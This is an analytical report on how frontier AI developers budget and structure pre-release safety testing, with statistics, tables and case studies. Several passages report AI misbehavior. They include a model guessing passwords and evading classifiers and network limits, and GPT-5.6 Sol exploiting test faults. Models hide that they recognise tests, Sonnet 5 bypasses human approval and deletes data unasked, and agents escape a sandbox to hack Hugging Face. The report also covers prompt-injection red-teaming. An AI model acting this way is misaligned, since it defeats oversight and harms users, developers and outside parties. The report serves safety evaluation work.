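| 5 working days | 48 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 8 person-days |
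| 10 working days | 216 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 28 person-days |
| 20 working days | 552 | 3.3 | 13.0 | 68 person-days |

A tester with sole access for five days can run almost as many tests as one with a quarter share for ten. Asking for a higher limit may be the least disruptive way to run more tests, since it doesn't delay the launch. But it gives the experts no extra time, whereas extending testing from five days to ten more than triples the time they have.

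### What drops out first

With five days and a quarter share, the question sets and hacking ranges take 27.5 of the 48 hours. One attempt at each agent task takes another 17 hours. That leaves 3.5 hours, far too little for the behavior audit or a restart after a fault.

Running each agent task once instead of six times makes it much harder to conclude that a model can't do something. A model that succeeds at a task one time in five has a 74% chance of succeeding at least once in six attempts, but only a 20% chance in a single attempt. METR's overall measure, the length of task a model completes half the time, is affected less because much of its uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

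Shortening each attempt also saves time but can change the result. ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, has 869 tasks. With 40 attempts running in parallel, trying every task once takes up to 130 hours if each attempt is limited to six hours, and up to 43 hours if the limit is two. Anthropic ran both versions and described Opus 5 as approaching the stronger Mythos 5 under the two-hour limit. A tester with time for only the shorter version might underestimate the gap between the two models.

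| Window, with a quarter share | What no longer fits | What testers can no longer conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 working days | Uplift trial | How much the model helps real people with a dangerous task |
| 10 working days | A second full round, most new tests | That all the results hold for the final model, or that a new kind of danger is absent |
| 5 working days | Behavior audit, repeated attempts, most red-teaming | How the model acts unprompted, or that it can't do a given task |

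In five days, testers can still tell whether the model is clearly stronger than its predecessor on existing tests. This may be enough for a small upgrade.

Of two METR evaluations, the shorter had a narrower scope, though time may not have been the reason. The three-week evaluation of GPT-5 covered the risk that a model might sabotage the company developing it. The two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max left out this risk. METR explained that a convincing assessment might need much closer cooperation with the developer.

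### How many trials a rare behavior needs

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each independent trial, the number of trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case is:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The last column assumes half-hour sessions with 40 running at once.

| Rate | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing a case | Chance of seeing one in 1,000 trials | Running time for the 95% chance |
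| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Over 99.9% | 4 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 63% | 37 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 9.5% | 16 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 1% | 156 days |

The same approximation gives an upper limit on the rate when testers find no cases. If 3,200 sessions produce none, the rate is probably below 3 ÷ 3,200, or about 1 in 1,070. A reported rate of 0.0% is therefore hard to interpret without the number of trials.

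Common misbehavior shows up quickly in testing. AISI started models partway through sabotaging safety research and tested whether they would continue. Mythos 5 actively continued in 13.6% of samples, so 21 samples would have given a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. Opus 5 did so in only 2 of 1,482 samples, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 200.

Anthropic found even rarer behavior in Opus 5 when it monitored internal use. The model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions. In one case, an unfinished version that had been accidentally logged out of a service guessed common passwords to get back in. A test of 1,000 completions similar to internal use would have had less than a 10% chance of catching any attempt to get around restrictions. If the model produced a million completions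 a day, there could be up to 100 attempts daily.

The rate per session could be much higher, because an agent can produce many completions in one session. If each session had 100 completions and at most one attempt, 0.01% of completions would equal 1% of sessions. Testers can also choose situations that make misbehavior more likely. Anthropic's audit includes 163 scenarios that begin with real sessions offering good opportunities to undermine Anthropic's safety work. Choosing such situations makes problems easier to find, but the resulting rate no longer describes ordinary use.

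Testers also have to decide how often to repeat each prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a small Gemma model each prompt 100 times at each setting. Estimated failure rates were near zero after the first few samples and settled only after many more, so a few safe answers to a dangerous question are weak evidence that the next one will be safe.

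Several newer methods try to avoid the huge samples. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare a model's token probabilities before and after safety training. They reverse the change that the training made, and exaggerate the reversal until failures become common enough to count. They then estimate the rate in the real model:

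log(real rate) ≈ log(amplified rate) − slope × distance

The distance is how far they pushed the probabilities, and the slope is how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes over that distance. In their main example, the model should write code that compares two passwords without leaking information through timing. At the chosen amplification, it failed in 124 of 1,024 runs, which was enough to estimate both the rate and the slope. In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly counted rate. About 1,000 labeled runs were enough for rates near 1 in 100,000, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of runs.

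This method could save a developer weeks, but the experiments used short pieces of code rather than long agent tasks. It also needs the full token probabilities of two versions of the model, which outsiders with ordinary API access don't have. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes an alternative that retrains the model to make the rare event more likely, which requires access to the model's weights. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method closer to what outsiders could use. It measures how likely each of a small set of queries is to produce a bad answer, then forecasts the worst case among the far larger number of queries after release.

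### Why more days may not help

A longer testing window makes estimates more precise, but it doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. This can happen when a model recognizes that it is being tested, a problem that made Apollo's good results for Opus 4.6 hard to interpret. Such a model may also hide what it can do. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Running the same recognizable test for twenty days instead of five measures more precisely how the model behaves when it knows it is being tested.

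Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first model that Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, saw mention unprompted that it might be in a test, in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. The summary of Hobbhahn's talk in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* gives a later rise from 2% to 20.6%. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily have worked out that it was doing a METR task.

The trend in how often models mention that they might be in a test has since become less clear. In Anthropic's audit, Opus 5 did so less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5. In AISI's more realistic scenarios, it mentioned this in 9.8% of samples from one test and 2.8% from another. But when AISI asked it to tell real sessions from artificial copies, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 72% for Opus 4.7.

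A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* cites Mythos as a recent example of a model that did this with no trace in its written reasoning. Anthropic found similar signs inside Opus 5. While checking expenses, the model noticed that it would count a receipt twice and wrote that it would mention the overlap, but the final report left this out. The tool for reading its internal activity produced phrases about a lenient grader, although nobody had mentioned grading. Such readings are uncertain, but they show why a test can't be trusted just because models voice less suspicion. AISI's more realistic scenarios and studies of internals are better remedies than extra runs, and both depend mainly on preparation and access.

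When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated by exploiting faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. Counting the cheating as failure gave a task length of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. More runs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't settle how to score the cheating.

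Tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic dropped a hacking benchmark called CyberGym from its Opus 5 evaluation because the best models scored near the maximum. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tests what models can do without written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of its 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 had saturated only four. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length.

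Replacing these tests can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking test would require unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing began, and EquiStamp would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. Money is also a constraint with existing tests. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that companies have supplied access and tokens. The amount a developer supplies can therefore limit the size of a test as much as the time available does.

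### How far automation can replace time

There is a good case that automation makes short testing windows adequate. Fixed tests can start within hours of a new checkpoint, and the same program can repeat them on the final model. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes Hawk, a free platform that runs evaluations at very large scale and is available to at least one government body. AI can also do much of the reading. Anthropic used Opus 4.8 to summarize about 1.5 million episodes from Opus 5's training, far more than a team of people could read.

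Automation already reduces the work of checking for cheating. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's automatic monitor examined 385 runs and flagged 27, so reviewers could concentrate on those. The monitor had missed 5% of known examples in an earlier check. Reviewers judged 14 of the flagged runs to be real cheating. Marking these as failures cut the estimated task length from 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes, so skipping the human review would have changed the result. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the decision about what counted as cheating changed the estimate more than twentyfold.

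Red-teaming can be partly automated. Gray Swan, a security company, supplies an AI attacker that hides malicious instructions in material a coding agent reads. It made 200 attempts against Opus 5 in each of 40 scenarios, and with no extra safeguards in place, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded. But the attacker had learned its methods on earlier models, so it could miss a weakness new to Opus 5. A contest in which people attack the latest model was still being set up when Anthropic published these results.

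Uplift trials are the hardest safety tests to speed up. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model the steps for making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models without safety classifiers. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had to keep cells alive over several rounds of growth, and faster computers can't shorten that process.

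In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only nine people across both groups succeeded, so the trial couldn't rule out a moderate benefit. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of the time scored very well on biology benchmarks, so a tester using only automated question sets would probably have expected a much larger effect.

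Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session and one day after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.6. The trial did not test that model. Even a 20-day window is far too short for such a study, and Anthropic may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running uplift trials periodically instead of for each release. Testers could then compare a new model's automated scores with those of the models in the latest trial, though a much stronger model would need a new trial.

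## Deciding how much testing a mid-tier model needs when a stronger model was tested first

A developer can often use tests of a stronger model to judge what a mid-tier model can do, which saves weeks of work by experts and volunteers. Behavior, safeguards and access still need new tests, because a less capable model can be worse on all three. Anthropic relied on tests of stronger models when it assessed the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and its system cards give enough detail to check whether this was justified each time.

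### What Anthropic skipped for Sonnet 5

Before releasing Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026, Anthropic had assessed several stronger models, including Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. It concluded that Sonnet 5 "does not advance our capability frontier" and therefore shortened the model's assessment. In biology, it ran only automated tests, with no expert red-teaming or uplift trials.

The automated tests were still fairly thorough. Some required the model to plan how to obtain a virus, answer virology questions that included images, or design DNA fragments that would get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. Two others measured how well it could design biological sequences or predict how they would work. Anthropic ran the tests on several snapshots and on a version without safeguards, then reported the best score from each test to estimate the most the model could do.

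| Area | What Anthropic ran | What it left out | Earlier models behind the conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weapons | Five kinds of automated test | Expert red-teaming, uplift trials | Opus 4.8 |
| Automated AI research | Five automated tasks | Staff survey, capability index | Mythos 5 |
| Hacking | Four automated tests | Nothing stated | Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, for the level of safeguards |
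| Alignment | About 2,900 audit sessions and other tests | Some individual tests | Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 |

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a new risk analysis only if a model is "significantly more capable" than every model it has already analyzed in public. Separately, Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials and similar work for models that don't push the capability frontier. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further in its recommendations for the whole industry and suggests that one analysis might cover a broad category of models.

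### Rules at OpenAI, at Google and in Europe

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers other deployments that could plausibly reach a danger threshold OpenAI's existing safeguards report doesn't address. Its examples include distilled models, but only those whose capability rises unexpectedly. A cheap model that stays well below the flagship in capability can therefore fall outside the framework.

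GPT-4.1 was an early example of a model getting less scrutiny for this reason. OpenAI released it on 14 April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model". A month later Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3 in intelligence. But o3 came out two days after GPT-4.1. In the comparison OpenAI published at GPT-4.1's launch, GPT-4.1 scored highest on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, with 55% against 49% for o3-mini.

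Within days, outsiders found two problems with the model's behavior that a comparison of intelligence would not have revealed. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, reported that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o after both had been trained on insecure code. The security company SplxAI ran about 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o.

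Google's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) commits the company to regularly evaluating its most powerful models and any that could show an exceptional gain over earlier ones. Google may test other models too, but this wording doesn't require it to.

The EU's rules are the most detailed. Appendix 2 to the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) has companies compare models separately for each systemic risk. The stronger model, called the safe reference model, must have been through the full risk assessment or have gone on sale before the Code appeared. The new model counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three main conditions:

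- The company foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
- The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference in the models' design, behavior, tools or safeguards is likely to raise the risk.

The company may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk. A company whose model qualifies can do without external evaluators. It also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

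The second condition is stricter than Anthropic's trigger because it applies to every relevant benchmark. A model could be weaker than the reference overall and still fail the European test because of a high score on one biology benchmark.

### Four premises

The argument for a lighter assessment depends on four premises:

1. The new model is no more capable than the reference model in any dangerous domain.
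2. It is no more inclined to misbehave.
3. Its safeguards are at least as strong.
4. Its release gives nobody more opportunity to do harm.

If all four premises are true and the reference model's risk was acceptable, the new model's risk is acceptable too. Anthropic's cards contain evidence on each premise, though Anthropic doesn't present the argument this way.

The premises also have to hold for the same reference model. Mythos 5 is more capable than Sonnet 5, but only vetted partners can use it, so its assessment doesn't show that releasing a model to everyone is safe. Opus 4.8 was generally available, which makes it a better reference for access, but it was much closer to Sonnet 5 in capability.

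### When the weaker model scores higher

Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview in biology, although Opus 4.8 did better on two tests. In the first, a DNA design test, Opus 4.8 got designs past screening for seven of ten pathogens, while Mythos Preview did so for none. Anthropic said this was because its grading program had wrongly penalized a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. In the second, models ranked RNA sequences by how well they would work. Opus 4.8's ranking had a correlation of 0.786 with the true order, compared with 0.768 for Mythos Preview.

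Anthropic then added a measure that covers only the top 5% of sequences, because those are the ones a laboratory would make. On that measure Opus 4.8 scored −0.029, no better than guessing, and Mythos Preview scored 0.214. Restricting the measure to those sequences is sensible, but Anthropic seems to have introduced it after seeing the first result, which makes it weaker evidence than a measure chosen beforehand.

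Opus 5 was a harder case because Anthropic could not have ranked it below Mythos 5 on the automated tests alone. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the virology questions, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5, and equaled or beat Mythos 5 at predicting whether the protein shell of a harmless virus would assemble properly. It also did slightly better at designing RNA, although Mythos 5 kept a small lead on most measures of that task when the models could study graded earlier attempts.

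Anthropic relied instead on a small experiment. Each model had 24 hours to run a $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 attempted the task twice, at different effort levels. In one run, it gave up on telling the two proteins apart and produced 17 unranked designs. In the other, it produced no designs and gave no output for the last eight hours. It got stuck checking its own work in both runs.

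This is useful evidence about a weakness that short tests miss, but it comes from only three runs. If the two models were equally likely to succeed and exactly one run succeeded, the chance that it was the Mythos 5 run would be one in three. With four runs of each model and exactly four successes, the chance under the same assumption that all four were Mythos 5 runs would be only one in 70. All eight runs could be done in parallel within a day.

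The limited evidence matters more here because Mythos 5 was already close to Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons. A small advantage over Mythos 5 could have put Opus 5 over that threshold. Anthropic assessed Opus 5 as below it and again ran no expert red-teaming or uplift trials in biology.

Anthropic has questioned a score that made a model look safer, although there is a risk that companies will question only scores that make a model look dangerous. Sonnet 5 scored slightly below Opus 4.7 on one virology task, and Anthropic did not count this as a real loss of ability. It pointed out that the model had skipped small steps that earned marks, and that limits on outside services had made part of the task impossible.

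The comparisons can also contain errors. One hacking test asks models to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic says Sonnet 5 failed to score on 45.5% of targets and was slightly less capable than Opus 4.8, which failed on 38.5%. But Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 gives a failure rate of 61.5%, and its card for Opus 5 gives 38.5% as Opus 4.8's success rate. It looks as if someone swapped successes and failures in the Sonnet 5 card.

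If so, Sonnet 5 scored on 54.5% of the targets and Opus 4.8 on 38.5%, and Sonnet 5's best score was also higher. A difference in the test software might explain part of this, since the Sonnet 5 chart marks some results as coming from an older version. Opus 4.8 was well ahead on the other three hacking tests, so it is probably still better at hacking overall. But Sonnet 5 may be better at finding flaws without guidance, and its safeguards don't block that activity by default.

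### Behavior has to be measured each time

In the behavior audit, Sonnet 5 was somewhat less well aligned than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. One of Anthropic's concerns was Sonnet 5's habit of taking shortcuts around human approval. For instance, it created other AI agents to approve its work, and deleted information without the confirmation the user had asked for. During training, it also overwrote a colleague's code fix without asking, reasoning that the changes weren't "real".

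By contrast, Opus 5 was about as capable as Mythos 5 and scored better on most alignment measures. So a model's capability is a poor guide to how it will behave, and a developer can't assume a model will behave well just because a stronger one did.

Anthropic argued that Sonnet 5's lower capability limits the harm it can do. In tests where a model had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor, Sonnet 5 almost never succeeded. The argument applies well to sabotage that depends on concealment, but poorly to deleting files, which takes no special skill.

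Anthropic also couldn't audit the best reference model, Mythos 5, before Sonnet 5's launch, because Mythos 5 was off sale after the American export-control directive. Its earlier results weren't comparable because Anthropic had since changed the AI model that conducts the audit. Mythos 5 was also left out of the updated conversation tests and a bug bounty because it was unavailable.

Monitoring of internal use can sometimes make up for missing tests, but Anthropic's staff had used Sonnet 5 too little for monitoring to reveal much. Anthropic also flagged the second half of the model's training run as "unhealthy". It mentions this only as a possible reason for poor results on factual questions, but tests of another model can't find a problem specific to one training run.

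In about 6% of audit transcripts (roughly 170 of 2,900), Sonnet 5's outputs expressed suspicion that it was being tested, mostly in the most extreme scenarios. Anthropic called this rate significantly higher than in earlier models. Two other measures were less worrying. Sonnet 5's internal activity distinguished tests from real use about as well as Mythos 5's, and when Anthropic asked the models afterwards how realistic a session was, Sonnet 5 was worse at telling the difference. This mixed evidence doesn't support Anthropic's decision to run fewer alignment tests, which it made on the grounds that a model behind the public frontier has "a more bounded and predictable set of risks".

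### Safeguards, access and price

Opus 5 has nearly the same hacking safeguards as Fable 5, except that users can ask it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5 blocks. Anthropic made the change to help programmers find flaws in their own software. Yet finding vulnerabilities is also the hacking skill in which Opus 5 comes closest to Mythos 5. It scored on 79.4% of the open-source targets, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, although it was much worse at turning flaws into working attacks.

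The change may well help defenders more than attackers. But the assessment of Fable 5 isn't evidence of that, because Fable 5 had a stricter rule. Anthropic tested the new safeguards separately. One outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 100 hours trying to get past them and completed one harmful task, using a method Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. Another, 10a Labs, spent about 16 hours and completed none.

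Safeguards can also change how the whole system behaves. When a classifier redirects a request from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8, the combined system is slightly less aligned on some measures than Opus 5 alone, because Opus 4.8 is less aligned. Anthropic still considers the combination safer, since Opus 4.8 is less capable. Testing the two models only separately would miss this interaction.

Opus 4.8 shows how wider access can add risk without any gain in capability. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organizations but sold Opus 4.8 to everyone. The wider release created two new ways for a misaligned model to do serious harm: undermining research at other AI companies and influencing decisions in major governments. Anthropic admits that it can monitor outside use much less closely than its own.

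The assessment still rated the added risk as small, partly because Opus 4.8 was not much more capable than Opus 4.7, which was already generally available. It therefore used Mythos Preview as the reference for capability and Opus 4.7 for access. That is reasonable only if the improvement over Opus 4.7 was too small to matter.

A lower price also increases access, so a mid-tier model can be more dangerous than a flagship with the same ability and safeguards. If the mid-tier model costs a fifth as much, an attacker can make five attempts for the price of one on the flagship. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, that could raise a 10% chance of success to 41%.

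### How small gains add up

Anthropic carried over its conclusion about novel biological weapons to Opus 4.8 from Mythos Preview, which had been through expert red-teaming and uplift trials. A month later, it did the same for Sonnet 5, using Opus 4.8 as the reference. Sonnet 5 was therefore linked to the evidence from human participants only through two successive comparisons. Anthropic's publication trigger allows such chains because any model whose risks the company has publicly analyzed counts as a reference, even if the assessment was light.

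The danger is that each model could be slightly stronger than the last without anyone noticing. How much could go unnoticed depends on the uncertainty in the scores:

upper limit on the gain = S(new) − S(reference) + 1.645 × √(SE(new)² + SE(reference)²)

Here S is a model's score and SE is its standard error. The result is a one-sided 95% limit, which means that a larger gain would be hard to reconcile with the scores. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3. The published intervals imply standard errors of about 2.4 and 2.1, so the limit is:

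0.8 + 1.645 × √(2.4² + 2.1²) = 6.0 points

Opus 5 could therefore be up to six points ahead of Mythos 5, although Anthropic rightly calls the two scores statistically indistinguishable. Six points is about five months of progress at the frontier's recent rate, if a point on Anthropic's index represents about as much progress as a point on Epoch's. The true upper limit is probably lower because the two models were scored on many of the same tests, which cancels some of the error.

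Suppose a company can't detect a gain of less than 3 points. It fully assesses model A, which has a true capability of 150, and the safety conclusion for A would stop being valid at 155. Every seven weeks the company releases a model that is 2 points better than the last, which is roughly the frontier's recent pace.

| Model | Weeks after A | True capability | Gain over the previous model | Gain over A |
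| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 150 | | |
| B | 7 | 152 | 2, undetected | 2, undetected |
| C | 14 | 154 | 2, undetected | 4, detected |
| D | 21 | 156 | 2, undetected | 6, detected |

If the company compares each model only with the previous one, it finds no gain in any of the three comparisons, and D crosses the limit without a full assessment. If it compares every model with A, it notices the gain at C, seven weeks before D comes out. The largest gain that can go undetected after k comparisons is 3k points if the company compares each model with the previous one, but stays at 3 points if it always compares with A.

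The undetected gains are unlikely to cancel out, because companies try to make each new model better. Comparing the new model directly with A avoids the problem and takes almost no extra work if A's scores on the same tests are on file. If A took an easier set of tests, the company needs to run A on the new ones, so it should keep A available to testers.

Applying this check to the real chain is reassuring.

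| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology questions with images | 0.574 | 0.470 | 0.45 |
| First long virology task | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Pathogens for which a DNA design passed screening | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Sonnet 5 scored above Opus 4.8 on the long task but below Mythos Preview on both virology tests. It scored higher than Mythos Preview on DNA, but Anthropic considers Mythos Preview's zero there a grading error. These figures give little reason to think that Sonnet 5 exceeded Mythos Preview, which had been through the human tests.

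The meaning of a conclusion can also change from one model to the next. Between the cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons. Under the old version, a model had to "significantly help" threat actors cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the new version, it has to be able to replace scarce human experts, which is harder to meet. But the weapons' potential damage now only has to be comparable to COVID-19's, which is easier to meet. Anthropic regards the change as a clarification and says its earlier arguments still apply. Because one part of the threshold is higher and another is lower, that claim needs an argument for each model.

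### Why testing less can be right

The best reason for a lighter assessment is that testers are scarce. Anthropic made at least nine releases from January to September 2026. Running an eight-week uplift trial like the one by Hong and colleagues for each release would have required at least 72 weeks of trials in a 39-week period, with about 1,400 volunteers. Most of those trials would have tested models weaker than one already studied. The same experts could learn more from a longer study of the next Mythos model.

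Some tests also can't change what the company does. Anthropic already assumes that Sonnet 5 could significantly help people with basic training make known biological weapons, so it protects the model with classifiers, access controls and defenses against theft. An uplift trial that confirmed this assumption wouldn't lead to more protection. In that situation, it makes more sense to test whether the safeguards work.

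This second reason applies to known weapons but not to novel ones, because Anthropic has concluded that Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 fall below the novel-weapons threshold. A model that crossed it would need protection for a wider range of uses. An expert study was unlikely to change the decision for Sonnet 5, which scored well below Mythos 5 on virology questions. Leaving out the experts was much harder to justify for Opus 5, because it matched a model near the threshold and a study could have changed the decision.

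### Which tests to repeat

A developer can decide how much to test in five steps:

1. For each danger, choose a reference model that has itself been through the expensive tests. Note which version of the threshold applied and keep the model available.
2. Before seeing any scores, set the tests, the effort level and the largest gain that would be too small to matter. Use a smaller margin if the reference model was close to a threshold.
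3. Run the automated tests and compare the new model directly with the reference. If the upper limit on the gain is within the margin for every important test, carry over the results from experts and volunteers. If it isn't, bring in experts for that danger or run more tests to narrow the uncertainty.
4. If a high score looks like a mistake, check it with a new experiment that has several runs of each model. Until the results are in, treat the new model as the stronger one.
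5. Test behavior and safeguards on the version customers will get, and list every change in price, access, tools and settings since the reference model.

| Test | Repeat for every model? | When to do more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated tests of dangerous capabilities | Yes | The gain could exceed the margin |
| Behavior audit, including signs that the model recognizes tests | Yes, in full | The model behaves worse than the reference |
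| Attacks on the safeguards | Yes | A rule or classifier has changed |
| Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents or web pages | Yes | The model gets new tools |
| Expert red-teaming of capabilities | No, if the gain is within the margin | Automated scores are close to a threshold |
| Uplift trial | No, if the gain is within the margin | A new model clearly passes the one in the last trial |
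| Staff survey on automating AI research | No, if the model is clearly weaker | The model equals the best one in internal use |
| Analysis of how harm could happen | No, if access is unchanged | More people can use the model, or use it more cheaply |

Every model should be tested for resistance to hidden instructions because the results vary unpredictably. In browser tests without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5. When the models operated ordinary desktop software, attacks succeeded less often against Mythos 5 (0.82%) than against Sonnet 5 (2.25%).

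The automated tests on this list are close in size to the full round in the earlier schedule, so they just fit into five working days if one team has all the capacity, but take ten if four teams share it. Human testers need more time to attack the safeguards, and experts need additional days if the comparison with the reference model fails.

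## Moving safety tests out of the last weeks before release

Tests in the last weeks before a launch come too late for some of the worst risks, because a model can do harm while its developer is still training it, testing it or using it for research. In 2026, companies began to move part of the work earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work with internal records, and Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Running automated tests during training is probably the cheapest change. No method covers everything, so a company still needs a short round of tests on the final version.

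### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that powerful AI models pose risks before release because thieves can steal their weights, employees can misuse them, and AI agents working inside the company could sabotage its research. If staff have already used a model for weeks, tests just before its public release come too late to prevent these harms.

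Training is also harder to undo than a release. A company can take a model off sale, but once the weights exist, someone can steal them. METR still considers testing before release necessary, but wants companies to check for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

The clearest example came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the agents were trying to do better on an internal evaluation and had passed notes to one another for months beforehand. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic disclosed the same month that Claude models had hacked three companies during tests that ran without the monitoring it uses on public versions.

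Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest here, since it wants the access it recommends, but the order of events supports the argument. Running the same tests earlier would not have been enough, because the agents escaped from a test. An early checkpoint with its safeguards off needs especially strong containment, since nobody knows yet what it can do.

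### How far internal models were ahead

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* estimates that Anthropic's internal models were about 5 points ahead of its public ones on the company's own capability index, on average, from late February to late September 2026. The estimate averages the daily gap, using a METR chart that dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it. Allowing for the weeks when Fable 5 was off sale raises the gap to 5.4 points, and another variant gives 4.5.

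At the frontier's rate of 14 points a year, 5 points equal about 130 days of progress. Anthropic may have been moving faster, since METR estimates that the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If the earlier rate was 14 points a year, the 5-point lead equaled about 70 days of progress. Both figures assume that a point on Anthropic's index represents as much progress as a point on Epoch's, but either is far longer than the week outside testers typically get.

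Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their research. That would end the internal lead, but it would give a company a strong reason to release a model before finishing the tests.

### Testing checkpoints during training

The simplest way to start earlier is to run automated tests on checkpoints. AISI suggests testing when a model outscores the previous best model on general benchmarks, whether that happens during training or after release. Testers would also need to run new tests when the model gains a tool, a longer context window or a fine-tuning option. This schedule ties testing to changes in ability and access, so testers don't waste effort when little has changed.

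Early test results give the developer time to act. In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a procedure for responding to signs of misalignment: find the approximate cause, rewind fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again, then change the plan if the same failure keeps returning. A team that finds the problem a week before launch would have to postpone the launch to do any of this. Companies do sometimes stop. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

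The question sets and the behavior audit need only modest computing power. In the earlier testing schedule, the question sets took about three hours with 160 runs at once and the audit took ten hours, so a developer could run both every week. Experts can't review every checkpoint, and their work fits better near the end of training.

An early checkpoint may lack an ability that appears later in training, so a good test result can soon be out of date. The developer may also adjust training until a warning sign disappears, and then can't easily tell whether the model has improved or has only learned to pass that test. Saving some tests for the final version helps with this second problem.

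### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work with a company's internal data and staff for weeks or months. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. The work took about 27 person-weeks, far more than a small team can do in a one-week window.

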